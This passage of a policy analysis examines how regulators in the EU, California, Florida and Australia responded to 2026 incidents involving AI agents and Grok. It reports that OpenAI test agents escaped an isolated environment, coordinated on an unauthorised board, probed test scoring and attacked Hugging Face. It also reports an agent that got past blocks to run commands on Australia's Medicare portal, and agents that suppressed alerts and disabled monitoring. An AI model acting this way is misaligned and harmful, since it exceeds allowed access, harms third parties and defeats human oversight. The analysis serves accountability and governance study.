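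The Commission imposed that fine anyway, which is some evidence that it won't simply give way. Pressure could still affect less visible choices, such as how long officials spend assessing a reply. National data protection authorities have more formal protection, because the GDPR requires them to be independent of their governments, whereas the AI Office is a department of the Commission. But a threat to close the American market might be more frightening to one small country than to all 27 together. Centralisation probably makes the enforcer better able to resist pressure, but it also means that anyone who wants to stop enforcement only has to pressure one body.

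Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for models, so it has no other regulator to wait for and does not face the volunteer's dilemma. But Articles 91 to 93 list what it may do and set no deadline for starting. National authorities can ask it to use its powers, scientists can send it alerts, and employees can use its new whistleblower tool, but none of them can fine a developer or order changes to a model.

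A second enforcer can make a frontier developer change its practices, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later the company restored it with clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI had no European establishment at the time, so Italy did not have to wait for a lead authority. National regulators still have their GDPR powers and could act against a frontier developer again, but only over personal data, so they might have no grounds to act against a model that helps criminals attack a power station.

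### National authorities and their sandboxes

The Act required member countries to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems by 2 August 2025. Germany, the EU's largest economy, was among those that missed the deadline, and it is uncertain how many countries have since caught up. When enforcement began a year after the deadline, the Commission still expected governments to ensure that these bodies were "appropriately designated and resourced", in the words of Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The high-risk rules have been postponed, which gives slower countries more time but also means that nobody yet knows whether 27 authorities will interpret those rules alike.

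The closest evidence comes from the national regulatory sandboxes. Ahern examined all 27 countries' preparations as of June 2025, and the different approaches she saw led her to worry that companies will shop around among countries. Governments have a reason to accommodate AI companies because they want them to settle in their country. She notes that venture capital investment in financial technology tended to rise where regulators had opened a sandbox. National authorities also have to guide companies on the law and later enforce it against the same companies.

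However, this evidence is about plans and does not show that any company has picked a country for its lenient sandbox. The gain from doing so may be modest. Ahern points out that a sandbox under the Act cannot relax the rules for the companies in it, and that completing one creates no presumption that a company's product is lawful. She asks for common guidance from the Commission and a board of national representatives, not for a single central sandbox. Frontier developers have even less to gain from picking a lenient country, because the AI Office supervises the products they build on their own models, wherever in the EU the developers are established.

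## The Hugging Face breach: one incident, several enforcers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser. The breach came about three weeks before the AI Office could use its new powers. By December, the office had sent OpenAI two rounds of questions, and the attorneys general of California and Florida had both cited the breach in court.

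### What happened and who knew

To measure how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI tested them in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

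Hardwareluxx dates the test to 9 July, and OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment, and says the company should have known sooner, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

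METR, the non-profit evaluator, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test's scoring worked, whereas Hardwareluxx writes that they wanted the answers.

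Either way, no human told them to attack anyone, which makes criminal law hard to apply. Hacking laws usually punish intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to find a person with that intent. Civil law is easier to use because it can hold a company responsible for careless testing or misleading statements.

### The authorities' responses

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the breach before announcing it, and that Anthropic had done the same with similar incidents, according to The Financial Express. In the United States, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI. The coalition believed OpenAI had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. Senator Josh Hawley opened an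 inquiry in September, Axios reported.

Two of the American cases did not begin with the breach. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the breach. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and added the breach to his case in September.

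| Authority | Date | Legal basis | Demand | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Investigation announced in August; subpoena on 29 September; lawsuit on 16 November | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Information, then safer testing, penalties and surrender of profits | Some answers; no ruling |
| Florida Attorney General | Lawsuit on 1 June; motion on 28 September | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; public nuisance | No new models without outside approval; limits on ChatGPT | No reported ruling on the motion |
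| Senator Hawley | September | Congress's power to investigate | Information about the breach | Inquiry opened; no power to penalise |
| FTC | Confirmed on 30 September | Probably consumer protection law | Not public | Industry-wide inquiry |
| EU AI Office | October; more questions on 6 November | AI Act, Article 91 | Number of incidents, models involved and effects in Europe | Replies on 24 November; formal proceedings planned |

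Several authorities acted within weeks, although the volunteer's dilemma predicts that each will be tempted to wait for the others. The first steps took little work because OpenAI had announced the breach itself, so an attorney general could start from published reports. The case was also famous, and both Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, publicised their actions on X.

California had a financial reason to hold back. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, but he asked for safer tests. Uthmeier, whose state has much less to lose, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless independent outsiders provide safeguards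 and approve the work. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, though this is roughly what one would expect if a home authority is willing to discipline a developer but reluctant to delay its new models.

### Why California relied on older laws

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) presents the investigation as part of a wider effort to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California law. The lawsuit followed in San Francisco on 16 November. IBTimes UK lists two claims in the complaint, neither of them under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

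The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. California argues that the risk unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit the tests bring to society.

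These laws suit the facts better than SB 53 does. The breach injured nobody and happened during a test, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's statements to a disaster on the scale the law defines. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can win by showing that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

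Bonta could still try to bring a violation of SB 53 into the case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. A judge could order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct, although profits from a failed test would be hard to calculate.

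The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 together, which is less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. California courts did this in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants, and the company still owed $302 million after an appeal.

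Public nuisance is the riskier of the two claims. A California appeal court accepted it in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few organisations and that a risk to everyone else is not yet a nuisance. In public, however, its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that Bonta appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but a company can seldom defeat a lawsuit by showing that others have done the same thing.

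Congress is also less likely to displace a US state's general laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place, so Bonta's lawsuit could survive a federal ceiling that removed most of SB 53. OpenAI might reply that a court order on how it must test models amounts to a new rule for frontier developers.

### Whether a Florida court can stop work in California

Uthmeier filed his motion in the circuit court for Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports that he asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. It would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval. OpenAI would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop describing it as safe.

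A plaintiff seeking such an order normally has to show that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act expressly allows injunctions.

OpenAI trains a model once for all its users, so an order to stop development would affect people far outside Florida. It would work like the best-shot case, in which one authority's action is enough. But that also means a single court could stop development by mistake. If courts in all 50 US states could issue such an order, and each had an independent 5% chance of issuing one wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong order would be about 92%.

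In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". The first demand in the September motion has no such limit, which exposes it to a territorial objection. A Florida court can hear claims about ChatGPT's sales there. But the US Supreme Court held in 2017, in a case against the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, that when a company's home is elsewhere, a court needs a connection between its state and the particular claim. OpenAI could argue that training a model in California lacks that connection to Florida. Uthmeier could reply that OpenAI sells the resulting models to Floridians, and that a court with power over a defendant can order it to act beyond the state's borders.

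The Constitution also limits how far one US state can regulate business in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Those farmers could still raise pigs as they liked for customers elsewhere, but a ban on development would give OpenAI no such choice. A ban on selling new models in Florida without outside approval would be much easier to defend, and OpenAI would have to choose between seeking approval and leaving the Florida market.

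Free speech is another likely ground for objection. In a federal lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A First Amendment defense might be stronger against Uthmeier's motion than against a claim for damages, because American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. They have not settled whether creating an AI model counts as speech.

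Uthmeier answers these objections by arguing that OpenAI agrees with him. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the motion's claim that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the order. This is good rhetoric but a weak legal argument, because Altman wanted limits on every developer, and OpenAI replied to the motion that rules should cover the whole industry.

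A federal judge had returned the lawsuit to state court earlier in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a Florida judge will be the first to consider these objections. Nobody had reported a ruling on the motion by early December. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed. If the judge had granted the order at once, it would mainly have taken the decision to resume training away from OpenAI.

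### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The AI Office has clear authority over OpenAI as a provider of models in Europe, but it is less clear that the AI Act covers the breach. Article 2(8) excludes the research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover a model under test. A Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during a test, but says that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. The official's comments come from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes them in Italian.

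The official's reading makes practical sense, since a company attacked by an escaped model suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The Act's wording gives that reading less support. It defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. OpenAI never intended to test its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer a test of any kind, so the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to identify a duty that OpenAI broke.

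The exclusion may not cover all the agents. OpenAI said they ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable one it had not released, according to Engadget. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If this counted as placing GPT-5.6 on the EU market, the company could not claim that its July tests came before the model's release. The case might then depend on which model carried out which actions.

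Article 55 gives the Commission a way to avoid the argument about testing. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model, as KultureGeek points out. The Commission counts loss of control and "cyber offense" among these risks, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

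OpenAI was already providing advanced models to Europeans in July, so it had duties under Article 55 whatever the status of the unreleased model. This is probably the Commission's best argument. The company could respond that Article 2(8) limits Article 55, and that "development" in Article 55 means further work on a model already on the market. But that reading could leave the most dangerous period of a model's development outside the Act.

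OpenAI might also contest a fine because the attack happened in July, when it already had the duties but the Commission could not yet fine model providers. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, told Tech Policy Press that the timing was "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents, and this defence would not cover any that happened after the Commission gained that power on 2 August.

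*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU says its existing rules are sufficient. If the Commission fines OpenAI, the EU's courts will probably have to decide whether they are sufficient for tests.

### What the additional authorities contributed

Hugging Face discovered the breach before any of these authorities did. Its evidence came from its own systems, so it did not depend on OpenAI noticing the attack or reporting it honestly. A regulator that relied on OpenAI to report the attack would have waited until 20 July at the earliest.

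The authorities did better at finding out about other incidents. Bonta's figure of more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents came from the company's answers to his office. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These involve more than one company and include lesser misbehaviour, such as attempts to get past a monitor. Most of those investigated so far had no known effect in the real world.

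On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been. Bonta published his figure ten days later, and OpenAI's replies reached Brussels on 24 November. This apparent duplication meant that the Commission could compare what OpenAI told it with what the company had told California. When authorities question a company separately, it has to keep its answers consistent, and a discrepancy would show them what to investigate. Comparing answers would still not reveal anything that OpenAI had failed to notice.

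Bonta's power to subpoena OpenAI did not guarantee complete answers. Seven weeks after the subpoena, his office said the company had not answered its "detailed questions" about the extent of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. His office asked anyone else with relevant information to come forward, and a former employee or another victim might tell him more than a second subpoena would.

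Much of the remaining work was repetitive because Bonta, Hawley, the Commission and the coalition of attorneys general all wanted an account of the same events. OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but the engineers who understand the breach may also have to fix the test environment.

The possible remedies overlap less. A California court could dictate how OpenAI runs tests, and could easily enforce its order because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The Commission could fine OpenAI or restrict the sale of a model in the EU, but it would have more trouble supervising a laboratory in California. A Senate inquiry can only add publicity. The Commission may be most useful as a backup, since it would still have a case if Bonta lost in court or accepted a weak settlement. Bonta would likewise still have a case if the EU's courts decided that the AI Act does not cover tests.

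### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has announced several changes since July that no authority ordered. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly. It also reviewed its models' past activity, notified the organisations affected and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The pause in training was probably the most expensive change.

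The authorities compelled OpenAI only to answer questions. Bonta's subpoena and the Commission's binding requests had legal force, but neither required the company to change how it trains or tests models.

The investigations may still have contributed to the voluntary changes. OpenAI paused training four days before the subpoena, so the subpoena cannot have caused the pause, but Bonta had already announced his investigation and Hawley had already opened his inquiry. OpenAI had also found that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, which would have been a good reason to pause even without an investigation. Public evidence does not show whether the investigations, this discovery or both led to the pause.

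OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them. It promised to resume training only when "confident that we have additional safeguards in place", and it alone decides when that is. A court order for secure testing would still bind the company after public attention had moved on, and OpenAI would need a judge's permission to abandon the safeguards. California's lawsuit could make the largest difference here, even if the judge ordered little more than OpenAI has already promised.

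California has also responded outside the courts. CBS News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to strengthen safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control.

### Whether a regulator could have prevented the breach

In July no authority was routinely inspecting the environments where OpenAI tested its agents. SB 53 gave California's officials no right to inspect them, the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, and Illinois' audits will not start until 2028. The attorneys general of California and Florida can use their states' general laws, but they usually have no reason to until someone has been harmed or misled.

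An inspection might not have been enough, because OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness that its own engineers did not know about and that a visiting inspector could easily have missed. The outside approval Uthmeier proposed would have the same problem, and would help only if the approver examined the tests as well as the finished model.

Earlier warnings might have helped more. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI had known about this at the time and been required to report it, a regulator could have asked whether the company's other tests were secure. The three US state laws define reportable incidents too narrowly to require such a report when nobody is hurt. A wider duty would still fail if the developer did not know what its agents had done, which Virkkunen told ECO sometimes happens.

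Better monitoring was probably the best chance to stop the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face for over two days, so a watchful developer would have had many opportunities to intervene. No regulator could realistically watch every test, but it could require the developer to do so and penalise it for failing, which is close to what Bonta has asked the court to order. That order would also need to cover the security of the monitor, because in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

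## Countries without a leading developer: the Medicare breach and the action against Grok

California can take OpenAI to court in the company's home city, and the European Commission can restrict its sales in a market of about 450 million people. Most countries can do neither. When Australia learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier, it had few ways to respond. Indonesia and Malaysia, however, had blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January of that year because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children. Grok was available to the public in both countries, whereas the agent that entered the Australian website was internal to OpenAI.

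### How an agent entered the Medicare portal

The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in California. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

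Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures. When the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

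Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The table divides that delay into four parts, using Australian dates.

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI investigated before telling anyone in Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Officials checked OpenAI's email and passed the news up to the prime minister's office |
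| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Ministers knew but had not told the public |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems, but the Australian government's systems did not detect the breach, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

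According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the four-week delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He added that the company had no standard for deciding whom to tell and when. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September without mentioning the breach, and Kwon said Altman did not yet know about it.

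OpenAI finally sent an email to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September.

Some officials were also reluctant to publicise the breach. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement", according to Information Age. There may have been good security reasons for this, but the government was both the victim and the authority that would have to respond, and a victim can be embarrassed by its weak defences.

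### Which Australian laws applied

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to data protected by an access control. The offence can apply to someone abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so being overseas would not by itself have protected OpenAI. As with the Hugging Face attack, intent would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor must show that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. The Code can attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, including through a corporate culture that encouraged it, but OpenAI had asked only for research on medical spending.

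Nobody has tested in court whether the agent broke the law. Federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but the absence of an investigation does not establish this. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made the report itself. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

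Australia's laws on reporting breaches were even less useful, because they put the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked. Its privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal information it holds, and operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems. These laws did not require the developer of the attacking agent to tell anyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in Parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

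### What the October hearing obtained

A parliamentary committee on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, as AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). A committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays abroad. Altman declined and sent Kwon, who began with an apology at the Sydney hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

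Kwon also admitted to the committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Australian investigators could not have searched those records without the company's consent.

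OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately, even before it fully understood an incident, and to search its tests back to November 2025. Kwon said that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. As an example of the new approach, he said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but the committee had only the company's word that the monitoring works.

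The hearing probably had more influence than its legal powers suggest, because OpenAI wanted favourable decisions from Australia. LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres that were awaiting Australian clearance. Both companies also wanted looser copyright rules for training data. Using these as leverage would put at risk the investment that the Australian government wants from American AI companies. There is no public evidence that ministers threatened to refuse clearance because of the breach.

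### Whether an American reporting duty would have helped

The Australian government was unlikely to learn of the breach through California's or New York's reporting requirements. New York's law had not taken effect. California's had, but its narrow definition of an incident probably excluded this breach, as it did the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach to California, the report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to tell a foreign government.

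If OpenAI had instead owed a similar report directly to Australia for this kind of breach, with the time limit running from 12 August, New York's 72-hour limit would have required the report by 15 August, 26 days before the email. California's 15-day limit would have required it by 27 August, 14 days before the email.

Neither time limit would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not noticed the breach, but a duty to monitor agents during tests could have. A duty to report to a named office might have saved much of the nine days that the news took to reach the prime minister's office, because OpenAI would have known where to write and the office that received the report would have known what to do with it.

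### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would set up an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach, but it did not publish the review. It plans to put the new duties in a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

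The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on an AI incident blog, quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another recommendation is to protect developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. This would give companies a reason to report early, but it could also make it easy for careless ones to avoid punishment.

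The government is considering whether to require companies to keep security controls in place throughout development as well as after release. Unlike a law limited to products on sale, this requirement would cover the internal test that led to the Medicare breach. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluations by Australia's AI Safety Institute. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

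The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The offence would remove the main obstacle in the Criminal Code, because prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the agent to break in. They would still need evidence of how the company ran its tests, and most of that evidence would be in California.

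Australia's ability to collect a penalty would depend on what the developer stood to lose there. Suppose Australia provided 2% of a developer's $20 billion in yearly revenue. Leaving would cost the company $400 million a year in sales, and less than that in profit. It would probably pay a $50 million fine to stay, but it might leave rather than pay $5 billion. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that these companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Australia would then have the problem of getting those people into an Australian court.

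### The action against Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned at the time, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Because the images were public, authorities could discover the problem without access to xAI's computers.

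The table shows the main official actions of early 2026 beside the company's changes.

| Date | Authority's action | Legal basis | Company's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful images and report on its safeguards | Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules | |
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing investigation of X | French criminal law | |
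| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | Online Safety Act | |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | Digital Services Act (DSA) | |
| 9 January | | | Only paying subscribers can make images through Grok's replies on X |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | 2020 regulation on private online services | |
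| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok after sending two notices | Communications and Multimedia Act | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | Online Safety Act | |
| 14 January | California's Attorney General announces an investigation of xAI | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Grok on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing; further limits apply in some countries |
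| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop creating and distributing the images | Same | |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access | | |
| 26 January | European Commission opens formal proceedings | DSA | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access, subject to conditions | | |
| 3 February | French investigators search X's Paris office | French criminal law | |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection authority opens an inquiry | GDPR | |

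The authorities acted against Grok without waiting for each other, as they had after the Hugging Face attack. The evidence was public, and the victims included children. Ireland, the lead authority for X under the GDPR, was the last to act.

On 14 January, X said that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs to put real people in bikinis or similar clothing for any user. But it stopped Grok from generating new images of real people in such clothing only in countries where this was illegal, so a woman's protection from those images depended partly on the law where the user was.

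The changes also left gaps between products. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images of them in most attempts, even after they said that the people shown did not consent. Ofcom said it could investigate X under the Online Safety Act, but that the Act did not let it investigate images made with the separate Grok service in the same way. A company could therefore offer the same capability through two products while the regulator had full powers to investigate only one.

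### What moved the company

X restricted Grok to subscribers a day before Indonesia blocked it, so blocking cannot explain this first change. The restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and soon after India's. A threat to X's legal position may have contributed, though the restriction was a poor response to either authority because people who paid could still make the images. Downing Street called it insulting to victims.

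India threatened X with the loss of a legal protection rather than a fine. Under Indian law, a platform is not liable for what its users post as long as it meets certain duties. Indian officials later said that X had admitted its mistakes, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. This is the best evidence that a single authority's threat produced a result, although removing existing images is easier than changing what Grok can generate.

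The second change came after two blocks and a formal British investigation, on the same day as California's announcement. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%, but neither had fined X over these images. On 9 January, three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. If the companies had agreed, xAI would have lost access to customers in many countries at once.

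So much happened within five days that the timing does not show which event led the company to act, or whether it was responding mostly to bad publicity. However, the company applied some limits only where the images were illegal. Publicity alone would not explain that, so the law in at least some countries probably mattered. The company applied its ban on editing photographs everywhere, which suggests that it was also responding to something broader, or found one rule easier to run.

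Blocking did have some effect later, since Indonesia and Malaysia restored access only after the company had told them what safeguards it had adopted. But people could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and Grok still answered some Malaysian users through X. A complete block would have had to include X itself, which many people used for other things.

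An earlier dispute in Brazil gives clearer evidence that blocking can work. X refused to obey the Supreme Court's orders to suspend certain accounts, and closed its Brazilian office in August 2024. The court blocked the whole network at the end of that month. X then suspended the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid its fines, and the court restored access in October. The block probably caused X to comply, although the court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Musk's companies. Brazil had many of X's users, and a smaller country might have waited much longer for X to comply.

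### When the model is not for sale

A country that blocks a service stops people there from using it, but the service's owner can still send requests to computers in that country. If Australia had blocked ChatGPT before June 2026, OpenAI's agent could still have reached the Medicare portal, because the portal was on the public internet and the agent was running abroad. Services Australia could have refused connections from foreign IP addresses, but an agent that had already worked around one refusal might have found an Australian address to use.

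Australia could have punished OpenAI after the breach by blocking ChatGPT. OpenAI would have lost customers and might have improved its tests to win them back. But this pressure works only on a developer with something to lose in the country, and it would have hurt customers who had nothing to do with the breach. Australia would also have struggled to decide when to lift the block. Malaysia could check whether Grok still made the images, but Australia could not have checked whether OpenAI's tests had become safer unless the company let someone inspect them.

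A developer that does not sell in the country would lose nothing if the country blocked it. The country's protection against harm from the developer's internal agents would depend on its own defences, a warning from the developer, or an authority with power over the developer where it is based. Bonta's lawsuit mentions the Australian incidents, so a California court may do more about OpenAI's tests than any Australian authority can.

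## Outside evaluators and the failures they share

Australian officials learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI because nobody outside the company had been watching the test. Outside evaluators could give governments a second source of information. Several see models before release, but most cannot make a developer show them anything, and some of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests that the evaluators were running.

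### Who pays the evaluators and what they can do

| | Who pays | Access | Basis of access | Options after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government, about $80 million a year | Models before release, with some safeguards off | Agreement with the developer | Publish, brief ministers, help the developer fix the problem |
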